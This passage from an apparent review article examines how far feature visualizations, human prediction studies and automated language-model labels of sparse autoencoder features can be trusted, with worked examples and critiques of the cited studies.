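The researchers tested one network, one visualization method and units that represent whole classes. They chose these units because the intended meaning of each is known, which is not true of most features inside a network. They concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion is broader than their evidence, but the result is a good reason to run the same check on other networks and methods.

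### Why the highest point says little about the rest

Better search methods might produce images that the network processes more naturally. Geirhos and colleagues argue that this wouldn't solve the problem, because we can learn very little about a function's other values from its highest and lowest points.

Suppose the input is a single number, x, from 0 to 1, and a perfect search finds that the activation is lowest, at 0, when x = 0.2, and highest, at 1, when x = 0.8. The activation could stay at 0 until x = 0.5, rise in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.8, and stay there. It could also stay at 0 until x = 0.2, rise to 1 at x = 0.5, and stay there. Both curves fit what the search found, but at x = 0.5 the activation is 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

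Someone who knows only the two points can do no better at x = 0.5 than guess an activation of 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 for either curve. The theorem generalises this. Let D be any method of predicting a function from its lowest and highest points. For every function f in the classes it covers, there is another function f′ in the same class with the same two points, for which

max over x of |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

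Guessing halfway between the lowest and highest activation never does worse than this and doesn't require looking at the pictures, so the pictures can't guarantee any improvement. The theorem covers neural networks in general, and even functions that only rise or only fall. A related theorem shows that the two points can't guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

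Extra knowledge about the function can help. If we knew the curve's slope was never steeper than 2, we could rule out both curves above, since they climb with a slope of 3.3. The activation at x = 0.5 would have to be between 0.4 and 0.6. Researchers rarely have such a tight limit for a real network.

The theorem proves that every function has a misleading counterpart, but not that training tends to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple shapes that a network could easily learn, but leave open how often networks learn them. People can predict some units' responses from visualizations better than chance, which is compatible with the theorem because their guesses may happen to be right for those units.

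The researchers also looked at whether simpler units are easier to understand. Across 84 units, people tended to find a unit somewhat easier to interpret when the gradient changed direction less at the start of the search (a rank correlation of −0.36). But a second measure of simplicity, the straightness of the whole search path, had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). The researchers consider this evidence very preliminary.

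Real images can supply more points on the curve, but only if they cover its whole range. Showing only the five photographs that activate the feature most has the same weakness as showing an optimised image, because two functions can share their five highest points and differ elsewhere. Photographs that activate the feature moderately, weakly or not at all show more about where the activation begins to fall.

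### Using the images to form hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network, but not to confirm a claim about it. They also recommend always combining it with other methods, such as looking at real examples. Olah and colleagues gave similar advice in 2017, writing that the method would never be completely satisfactory by itself.

In one of their examples, an optimised image for a unit contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several deliberately different images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had fur texture. The real images that activated the unit were broadly consistent with a response to fur, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

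Optimised images can also help show what a feature responds to when photographs leave it unclear. Szokalski and Modrzejewski studied an SAE feature whose most strongly activating photographs had no object or texture in common. The optimised images consistently showed coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, which made it easier to see that the photographs shared a diagonal composition.

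The strongest of those optimised images reached an activation of 10.6, while the feature's maximum in normal operation was 3 to 4, so inferring the feature's ordinary behaviour from these images alone is risky. Researchers could easily test the idea the images suggested by arranging the same objects along a diagonal and along a horizontal line and comparing the activations.

### Making the images easier to read

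Recent methods are designed to remove the repeated patterns that make optimised images hard to understand. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image so that its activations inside the network resemble those of real images, instead of maximising a feature's activation.

For a class such as "tiger", VITAL starts with 50 photographs of tigers. It records how strongly each channel (a set of units that look for the same pattern at different positions) responds to them, and adjusts a new image until its activations have a similar distribution. To compare distributions, it sorts the activations by size:

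L = (1/n) Σᵢ (z₍ᵢ₎ − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest activation in the new image, and r₍ᵢ₎ is the average i-th smallest activation in the photographs. Suppose a channel has four positions and the photographs give averages of 0, 0, 1 and 5. An image that repeats a stripe everywhere might give 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a loss of 16.5. An image with activations of 0, 0, 1 and 5, at any positions, has a loss of 0.

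For a unit inside the network, VITAL uses the 50 image patches that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph. It also weights every activation by its estimated contribution to the unit's response. The weighting is meant to prevent the method from drawing grass behind a bird's beak just because the two often appear together.

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with older methods in a study with 58 participants. In the first part, participants saw a class name and scored from 1 to 5 how well an image reflected it. In the second, they scored how well an image for an internal unit matched real image patches that activate the unit. In the third, they described an image in their own words, and a language program measured how close the description was to the hidden class name.

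VITAL did best in all three parts. In the first two, it received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods, and in the third, its median similarity score was more than 0.2 higher. For one network, CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified 67% of VITAL's images, compared with 13% of those from MACO, a 2023 method, and 69% of real photographs.

These are large improvements in readability, but the study could not show whether the images were faithful to the network, because its scoring took the class name as the correct answer. If a network's dumbbell concept includes an arm, a faithful image should contain an arm, and participants might reasonably score it lower than a clean picture of a dumbbell. The comparison with real patches is also partly circular, since VITAL builds its images to resemble such patches.

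VITAL's reference photographs create a related problem. To visualise a class, the standard version makes an image whose internal responses in the network match those for photographs that people have labelled, rather than maximising the class score. If those photographs usually contain arms, an arm may appear in the image even if the class score doesn't depend on it. The network did assign 99.9% of the images to the intended class, but that doesn't show which parts of each image were responsible.

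The evidence of faithfulness is better for internal units. The researchers compared each unit's activations on generated images with its activations on the 50 real images that activated it most. On a measure where 0.5 means that generated and real images activate the units equally well, VITAL scored 0.56 and MACO 0.26 across 90 units. VITAL's images were therefore both easier to interpret and better at activating the units than MACO's.

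### Are more readable images more faithful?

Görgün and colleagues describe a trade-off between making an image easy for people to understand and keeping it faithful to the network's reasoning. Their standard VITAL image for "agaric", a type of mushroom, shows the whole mushroom. When they weighted the activations by their contribution to the class score, the image showed only the cap and its colouring. A mycologist would probably prefer the whole mushroom, but the partial one gives more information about a possible concept mismatch, because it suggests that the network may be ignoring the stem.

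Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the two aims as competing and try to balance them. Instead of searching for one best image, they sample from a reweighted collection of natural-looking ones:

q(x) = p(x) exp(βa(x)) / Z

Here p(x) is the probability of an image in the natural collection, β sets how strongly the feature's activation counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 90% of natural images don't activate a feature, 9% activate it to a level of 2, and 1% to a level of 5. With β = 1, the strongest group grows from 1% to about 49% of the samples, while images that don't activate the feature still make up about 30%. With β = 2, the strongest group makes up about 97%. Sampling with a moderate β therefore gives a more varied set of images than searching for the maximum would.

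The researchers approximate this by using a diffusion model to generate natural-looking images. They tested it on 100 random features of DINOv3, a recent image model, and tuned three methods to reach similar average activations, between 15 and 17. Four people and two AI models then saw four images at a time, without knowing which method had produced them, and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a concept.

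The raters gave the new method an average score of about 2.9, compared with about 2.0 for MACO and 1.8 for a method that steers a generator with text prompts. The gap between the new method and MACO varied widely by rater. One gave them 2.90 and 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02.

The study shows that one image can be much easier to read than another that activates the feature about as strongly. It doesn't show that the more readable image shows more faithfully what the feature responds to. The raters judged how clear a shared concept was, and the study did not test whether their descriptions applied to new images. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measures confidence and accuracy separately, and its examples include features that people named confidently but inaccurately.

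In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept a feature's activation at around 16 to 18 while pushing the image more and more strongly towards a text description. The image's content changed markedly, so a strong response did not determine what the picture showed, as with the site in the macaque brain. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their preference for natural-looking images may hide unnatural patterns that the model uses.

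Activation is not a reliable guide to readability either. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model of brain responses, targeting a region known to respond to faces. Repeated searches all produced face-like images, but the one with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. The paper recommends choosing representative images by inspection. This gives a clearer illustration but could mislead a reviewer, because someone who expects a face will tend to choose the image that looks most like one. Showing the results of every search would avoid this.

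Naturalness may also help less with text than with images. *ADAPT* (2026) describes searches for prompts that activate features in a language model. Penalising text that doesn't read fluently did not make the prompts much more interpretable.

A realistic image can mislead an expert reviewer more than a strange one. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hypothetical feature that responds only to grass, in a network trained on photographs where every cow stands on grass. A realistic visualization of a cow on grass would pass their check, and a reviewer would probably accept it as a correct picture of a cow. An ugly image of only grass texture would be more likely to make the reviewer ask whether the feature responds to grass rather than cows, which photographs of empty fields could help test.

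## Can people predict a feature's behaviour from the examples they are shown?

People who have seen images that strongly activate a feature can usually tell which of two very different photographs will also activate it. They do much worse when the photographs are less extreme, and they get some answers right by elimination, with little idea of what the feature responds to. Even a perfect score would show only that they had learned the model's concept, not that experts share it. Lay raters usually can't tell whether experts do.

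### The forced-choice experiment

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people understand a feature by asking them to predict what activates it. On one side of a screen, each rater saw nine images that activate a feature very strongly, and on the other side, nine that activate it very weakly. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each extreme, and the rater had to pick the one that activates the feature strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

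The features came from Inception-V1, and the examples were either photographs or optimised images. Raters scored 92% with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, and 82% with optimised images. They were also more confident with photographs and took about 3.7 seconds less per correct answer. Without any examples, they scored close to 50%. Only ten people took part, but in a second experiment, 23 people also did better with photographs, scoring 91% compared with 72%.

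The task gives photographs an advantage, because the new images are also photographs that activate the feature very strongly or very weakly. If a feature responds to feathers, most of the photographs that activate it strongly will show birds, and so will the new image that the rater should pick. A rater who wrongly concludes that the feature responds to birds will still answer correctly. Borowski and colleagues defend the design by arguing that people mainly want to know how networks respond to natural images. That is reasonable if the goal is prediction, but a reviewer may need to know whether the feature responds to feathers or to birds.

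### Covering part of the image

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether people can predict how a feature responds when part of a photograph is hidden. They took photographs that strongly activate the feature and made two copies of each, with a plain square covering a different place in each copy. One square reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Raters had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knows that a feature responds to a dog's eye, and not to its whole face, should pick the copy where the eye is visible.

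Raters scored 67% with optimised images and the same with photographs, but a group that saw no examples still scored 60%. Always choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object gives 63%, and so does always choosing the copy in which it covers the plainer area. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and reached only 73% with photographs and 69% with optimised images, so careless raters don't explain the low scores.

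The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation as the improvement it brings:

utility = P(correct | explanation) − P(correct | no explanation)

Photographs had a utility of about 0.4 in the original task but only 0.07 in the occlusion task. They helped people recognise similar photographs much more than they helped them work out which part of a photograph mattered.

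Raters also disagreed with each other, especially when they saw optimised images. Cohen's kappa between pairs of raters averaged 0.33 for those who saw photographs and 0.14 for those who saw optimised images.

The square had a fixed size, so it could cover more than the part that mattered, or only some of that part. The two copies of some photographs also had similar activations, and raters tended to do worse on those photographs. A more precise way of covering parts of a photograph might have produced higher scores.

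### Nine models and harder pairs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the original task again to test whether larger and newer models have features that are easier to understand. They tested 767 units in nine models, which had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

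Raters scored about 80% for every model when they were shown photographs. They did no better on any of the newer models than on Inception-V1, the oldest of the nine, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Photographs again helped more than optimised images.

The 80% score applies only to pairs of photographs from the two extremes. For two of the models, the researchers made the task slightly harder by choosing photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were optimised images. Raters did even worse when the photographs they had to judge came from the 95th and 85th percentiles.

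The activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign that the less extreme photographs formed a separate group that activates the feature for a different reason. Such a group would have made the harder task unfair. The simpler explanation is that raters had learned what the feature's strongest activations look like and little about the rest of its range. Geirhos and colleagues had shown mathematically that a function's extremes don't necessarily determine the rest of it, and the raters here faced that problem with ordinary networks.

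Researchers still use versions of this protocol. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026), raters matched clusters of 24 images. The researchers ran the same test on an untrained network, which shows how well people can match images when the network has learned nothing.

### Getting the answer right by elimination

If the images that activate a feature weakly all show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, a rater can pick the other photograph without knowing what the feature responds to. There were hints of this in the first study, where three participants told Borowski and colleagues that the weakly activating images had been important to their decisions. The researchers were also often surprised that people had found the right answer.

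In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Julien Colin and colleagues measured how much elimination contributes. They repeated the task for two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each feature's ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000). These images carry little or no information about what the feature responds to, so raters who relied on understanding the feature should have scored 50%. The raters scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials).

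The original scores are not comparable because the two models have different baselines. ResNet-50 looked easier to interpret, scoring 83% to ViT-B/32's 80%. Subtracting the baselines leaves 23 percentage points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32 (the paper gives 27), so ViT-B/32 now looks easier to interpret.

The reversal is less certain than the problem with the baselines. Correcting for the baselines in the same way as Cohen's kappa gives a different result:

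ResNet-50: (0.83 − 0.600) / (1 − 0.600) ≈ 0.58

ViT-B/32: (0.80 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) ≈ 0.57

The two models are tied on this measure. The uncertainty in the two baselines alone is also about 3 points either way, nearly as large as the corrected gap. The control experiment gives good reason not to compare raw scores between models, but it only weakly supports the claim that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable model.

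Knowing by elimination that corn doesn't activate a feature is arguably a kind of understanding, but a reviewer who knew only that could not say which concept the feature represents, let alone whether that concept is the right one.

Scores also depend on the wrong answers researchers offer. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people 48 strange patterns that an image classifier labels as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled a bagel. They told people to "think like a machine" and choose between the classifier's label and a random one. People chose the classifier's label 74% of the time, where chance is 50%.

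Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, repeated the test with ten of the patterns and four labels for each. When the wrong labels were random, people agreed with the classifier 49.8% of the time, where chance is 25%. When the researchers instead chose wrong labels that shared an obvious visual feature with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%. For instance, people had to decide whether a bright orange curve was a volcano, a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. People had mostly been ruling out labels that clearly didn't fit, and could rarely tell which of several plausible labels the classifier would choose.

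### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks in which raters could not answer by ruling out a wrong option. In both, raters saw an optimised image, the nine photographs that most activate a feature, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph the feature responds. In the first task, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. In the second, they described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

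The features came from SAEs trained on six models. To choose comparable features, the researchers used the same 559 photographs for every model and selected the three features that contributed most to the model's prediction for each photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

To score a click, let p be the share of pixels in the photograph's heatmap that are cooler than the clicked one, and p_μ the share that are cooler than the heatmap's average. The score is

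s = 0.5 × p / p_μ if p < p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ) otherwise

For example, if 70% of the pixels are below average heat, a click on a pixel hotter than 94% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.9. A click on a pixel of average heat always scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance level.

CLIP scored how well each person's description of a feature fit the parts of the photographs where that feature responds most. A language program then scored how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

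| Model | What it learned from | Click score (× 100) | Fit of descriptions | Similarity between raters' descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
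| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than the four models below it in the table on all three measures of interpretability. Those four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many later uses. The differences in fit are larger than they look because the scores span a narrow range, from about 0.19 for unrelated descriptions to about 0.35 for the best.

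Some results depend on how the heatmaps are made. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and SigLIP replaced DINOv2 in last place.

The click scores also don't fully remove the problem of unequal baselines. If 70% of the pixels are below the average, random clicks would score 0.40 on average, not 0.50. Features that respond to a small spot usually have more pixels below the average, so random clicks would score lower on them. ViT-B's features were among the most concentrated, which makes its high score more impressive. But people don't click at random. They may tend to click on the main object, which could earn a good score even if they don't understand the feature. Colin and colleagues report no group that clicked without seeing the examples, so we don't know how much the examples helped.

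The title refers to the finding that models that did better at tasks such as classifying images did not have more interpretable features. None of the correlations was statistically significant, but with only six models, even a strong correlation may not be. Models that were better at dividing images into objects tended to have features that matched their descriptions less well (correlation −0.77, p = 0.07), so the data don't rule out a trade-off between capability and interpretability. The clearest pattern was that models whose features respond to small, well-defined areas scored higher, with a correlation of 0.91 for clicks.

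### Confidence is a poor guide

Raters were most confident about DINOv2, although its features had the lowest click score, the least similar descriptions and the second-worst fit. The differences in confidence were small, with all six models between 3.38 and 3.68. More worryingly, raters were about equally confident in their descriptions of DINOv2 and ViT-B features, even though the two models' click scores were 15 points apart. Confidence correlated only weakly with a description's fit (0.34) and with its similarity to other people's descriptions (0.30).

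Confidence predicted accuracy better in some of the forced-choice tests. When Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs as examples, more confident answers were more often correct for almost all of the nine models, but this was true of at most two models when they used optimised images. Reviewers' confidence may therefore be a poor guide to whether they are right when the examples are optimised images.

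### Naming a feature is easier than predicting it

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller study in which people predicted how strongly a feature responds as well as where. The researchers kept the 16 of 21 participants who gave specific descriptions. Each person saw five bird photographs, each divided into 16 squares, with every square scored 0, 1 or 2 for how strongly an SAE feature responded there. They described the feature and then filled in the scores for ten new photographs. The study used two features, one for branches and one for water.

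Most people named both features correctly, but their predictions were less accurate. The average correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and it varied widely between people. Six of the 20 new photographs did not activate the feature at all, and only 7 of the 16 people marked all or almost all of these six correctly.

Two features are too few to show how interpretable SAEs are in general, especially since the researchers picked them from the most active ones and excluded people who gave vague descriptions. But the study shows that someone can name a feature correctly and still be wrong about its boundaries. Language models can similarly define a concept correctly but misapply it. Feature labels may therefore seem more accurate than they are, whether people or language models write them.

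### Predicting a concept and agreeing with it

All of these experiments compare people's predictions with the model's behaviour. Identifying a concept mismatch requires comparing the model's behaviour with an expert's judgment, which none of them does.

Suppose a feature in a skin-image classifier responds to any dark patch with an uneven edge, but its developers believe it represents melanoma. Lay raters look at nine examples, notice the pattern, and correctly predict the feature's response to 95 of 100 new photographs. The feature responds to 50 of them. A dermatologist sees melanoma in 20 of those 50 and in 10 of the other 50, because many dark patches are harmless and some melanomas are pale. The feature and the dermatologist therefore agree on 60 photographs, and Cohen's kappa is only 0.2. The raters could also have scored 95% if kappa had been 0.9, so their accuracy doesn't measure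 how well the feature matches the dermatologist's judgement.

It is still worth testing whether experts can predict a feature's behaviour before they review its examples. If the dermatologist mistakenly thought the feature responded to red patches, they would be objecting to a concept the model doesn't have. Even after learning to predict the feature, the dermatologist has to say whether the photographs show melanoma.

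People may not keep these two questions apart. Zhou and Firestone told one group to guess the classifier's label for each strange pattern from a list of 48, and asked another group to say what each pattern was, using the same list. Dujmović and colleagues later calculated that both groups agreed with the classifier on about 10% of the patterns, where chance is 2%. The people asked to guess the classifier's labels may have only reported what the patterns looked like to them. Neither group could answer "none of these", so someone who chose "bagel" for a golden blob may not have thought it looked like one. Expert reviewers need that option because they reveal a mismatch by rejecting an example.

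A low score from lay raters is also hard to interpret. Suppose a feature responds to a faint pattern on chest scans that radiologists recognise immediately. Lay raters might miss it and score 50%, so researchers would call the feature uninterpretable even though it matches part of the experts' concept.

Borowski and colleagues compared lay people with experts, found no significant difference, and suggested that future studies may not need experts. But their experts had experience with neural networks, and the images came from a general photograph collection, so the result is weak evidence about radiologists looking at scans. Colin and colleagues found that models had more interpretable features if they grouped broad categories as people do, while agreement with people on fine distinctions, such as between butterfly species, made no detectable difference. Specialists often depend on fine distinctions,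 so a model whose features are easy for lay raters to understand may still lack the features that matter to a specialist.

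## How far can automated feature labels be trusted?

Automated labels are fairly good at describing the texts that activate a feature most strongly. They are less reliable for weaker activations and for texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature. A high-scoring label also doesn't show that the feature matches an expert's concept. Researchers use automated labels anyway because an SAE can have millions of features, far more than specialists could examine.

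### How language models write and test labels

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline that several later studies have adopted:

1. Researchers run a large body of text through the model and record which tokens activate each feature. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens.
2. A language model reads 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a label.
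3. A second language model, the judge, sees only the label and some new passages, and predicts which of them activate the feature.
4. Researchers compare these predictions with the feature's real activations to get the detection score.

The judge can be the same model in a separate query. The researchers estimate that labelling a million features would cost about $200, and testing each label on 100 passages about 30 times as much.

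In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in the new passages are marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens activate the feature. A label that names the right word but omits its context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

The approach goes back to Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 had GPT-4 label individual neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. GPT-4 then used each label to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on each token, and they scored the label by the correlation between predicted and real activations. Later that year, as Paulo and colleagues recount, Huang and colleagues found that such scores don't measure how well a label predicts the effect of changing a neuron's activation.

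A label can correctly describe when a feature is active but be wrong about how it affects the model's output. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the texts that activate a feature with the words it makes the model more likely to produce. Among features with reliable descriptions of both, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%. For example, a feature might respond to mentions of cats and promote words such as "cute" and "lovely". An expert who reviews only the activating texts would miss this effect.

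### Labels that are too broad

Suppose a feature responds to chest tubes in radiology reports. Researchers test four possible labels on 100 reports that activate the feature and 100 that don't. They calculate

precision = correct "yes" answers / all "yes" answers

recall = correct "yes" answers / all activating reports

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Label | "Yes" to activating reports | "Yes" to other reports | Recall | Precision | F1 |
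|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tubes | 92 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Medical devices | 95 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Removal of a chest tube | 30 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Radiology findings | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The label "medical devices" is too broad. Using it, the judge finds nearly all the reports that activate the feature, but also accepts 40 others because they mention pacemakers or catheters. The label still has a respectable F1 of 0.81. "Radiology findings" fits every report, so it can't distinguish the ones that activate the feature, yet it scores higher than the label that is too narrow.

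The equal split between the two kinds of report also inflates the precision of broad labels. If the feature is active in only 1% of reports, the judge using "medical devices" would predict activation in about 4,055 of 10,000 reports, but only 95 of those would activate the feature. Precision would fall from 70% to about 2%. Real features can be even rarer. Paulo and colleagues estimate that activating passages make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text for each SAE feature.

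Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Some researchers report F1 and others report accuracy, which would be 0.50 for "radiology findings". *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses AUROC, the probability that a random activating passage gets a higher rating than a random inactive one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to the paper's title, most of the variation in label scores comes from choices in the pipeline.

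To catch bad labels, Liu and colleagues have a language model write texts that fit a label and near misses that fall just outside it, then check which ones activate the feature. For the label "medical devices", the model would write texts about pacemakers, which wouldn't activate the feature. If the label were "removal of a chest tube", the near misses would be about inserting one, and they would activate it. The score combines both checks the way F1 combines precision and recall, so a label has to pass both to score well.

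### Strong activations and weak ones

The choice of passages in the second step also affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues showed the labelling model only the passages that activated a feature most, it wrote concise, specific labels that did not cover weaker activations. When they sampled passages from the whole range of activations, the labels covered more but were sometimes too vague to be useful. People who saw only a feature's most activating photographs also had difficulty with less extreme ones.

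Testing labels only on strong activations won't reveal this problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on randomly chosen text fragments than on a mixture that included the most activating ones.

People's ratings of labels agree only moderately with the scores. Paulo and colleagues had people rate from 1 to 4 how well the labels of 81 features described particular passages. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) cites this study, among others, as evidence that label scores align closely with human assessments, which somewhat overstates the agreement.

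*Sparse Transformer* uses label scores to compare whole models, reporting an average accuracy of 0.866 for its main model and 0.605 for a conventional one with the same language-modelling performance. Each average covers 100 neurons, so the gap is unlikely to be noise. But the judge saw only 20 passages per neuron, so a neuron with a true accuracy of 0.87 could easily score about 0.1 higher or lower. A reviewer needs a much larger test to assess a particular feature.

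### Features that miss part of a concept

A label can score well even when the feature misses many of the texts the label describes. Suppose a feature labelled "watermelons" responds to only half of all texts about watermelons, and the texts it misses make up 1 in 10,000 of the passages that don't activate it. A random sample of 100 of those passages has only about a 1% chance of including a text about watermelons, so the label will probably score almost perfectly.

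Tian, Tian and Hu developed a test of feature sensitivity that does not use labels (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025). They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that also activate it.

They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on the small open model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to five or fewer of their ten new passages, and 23 of those responded to two or fewer. Chance could explain some of the 82, since a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would respond to five or fewer passages about 15% of the time. It would respond to two or fewer only about 0.2% of the time, so chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23.

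The features may have stayed inactive because the new passages were poor imitations. To check this, the researchers showed people several activating passages and one new text, without saying where the new text came from. People rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as "indistinguishable" from the activating passages, compared with 83% of 24 texts that did activate it. One of the researchers helped with the ratings, and both sets of texts were small, but the result suggests that most of the failures were due to the features rather than the passages.

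Whether two descriptions are indistinguishable, however, depends on who reads them. Two descriptions of a skin lesion might seem equivalent to a computer scientist while a dermatologist sees two different diseases. Experts would have to do this check for specialist concepts.

The test also leaves out many features. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 but kept only 2,061, excluding rare features and those that stopped responding to shortened versions of the passages that had activated them. Rare features and features that depend on long contexts may be especially important in specialist fields.

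Sensitivity averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features, but only 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. One known cause is absorption, where a general feature fails to respond to some relevant text because a more specific feature responds instead. For example, a "mathematics" feature may not respond to passages about algebra if the SAE also has an "algebra" feature. An expert who saw only the "mathematics" feature might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent algebra as part of mathematics.

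### High scores from untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether label scores differ between a trained network and one that has learned nothing. They took language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. They then trained SAEs on both versions and ran the labelling pipeline on 100 features from each SAE.

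For the larger models, the trained and randomised networks had similar fuzzing scores. The gap was wider for the smaller models. As a control, the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance.

A network with random weights still converts the same word into the same numbers each time, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find features in it that respond to particular words. The label "the word 'return'" may describe one of these features perfectly and correctly receive a high score, but the score doesn't show that training produced the feature.

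To measure how word-specific a feature is, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activations:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks, where researchers expect more abstract features. It was usually lower in randomised networks and did not rise in this way.

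The researchers tested only one family of models, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing meaningful in trained networks. Their result matters for expert review because a feature that responds only to the word "melanoma" could score highly for the label "melanoma". A dermatologist could expose the problem with a case that describes a melanoma without naming it.

### Comparing features with human annotations

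Another way to evaluate features is to compare them with concepts that people have already marked in the data. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues did this for SAEs trained on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). One of their datasets has bird photographs annotated with attributes such as "striped belly".

A single feature may cover only part of an attribute, so the method selects a small group of features. It first picks the feature whose activations best match the annotation. It then sets aside the images that feature covers, picks the feature that best matches the rest, and repeats these steps until the group's F1 stops improving. For example, if one feature responds to 60 of 100 striped bellies and another responds to 30 of the remaining 40, the pair has a recall of 0.9, even though neither does very well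 alone.

A match could still be accidental, because striped birds may tend to appear against similar backgrounds. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a plain breast in one and a spotted breast in the other. They calculated

score = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Here Δ_add is the average change in the features matched to the added attribute, counting a switch from off to on as 1 and the reverse as −1. Δ_rem is the same average for the removed attribute. If adding spots switches on the "spotted" features in 60% of pairs and removing the plain pattern switches off the "plain" features in 50%, with no switches in the opposite direction, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1.

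Both new measures dropped clearly when the researchers replaced the trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations. Three existing measures did not consistently separate these conditions. The two new measures sometimes gave conflicting results. For one type of SAE, using more features improved the match with the bird annotations but sharply lowered the score on the edited pictures.

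This only partly answers Heap and colleagues, who used trained SAEs on untrained language networks. Klotz and colleagues used untrained SAEs on trained image networks, and they did not test scores for labels written by language models. Their method can show whether a feature matches "striped belly" only because someone annotated striped bellies beforehand, so it can't identify a concept that nobody annotated.

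### Labels in medicine

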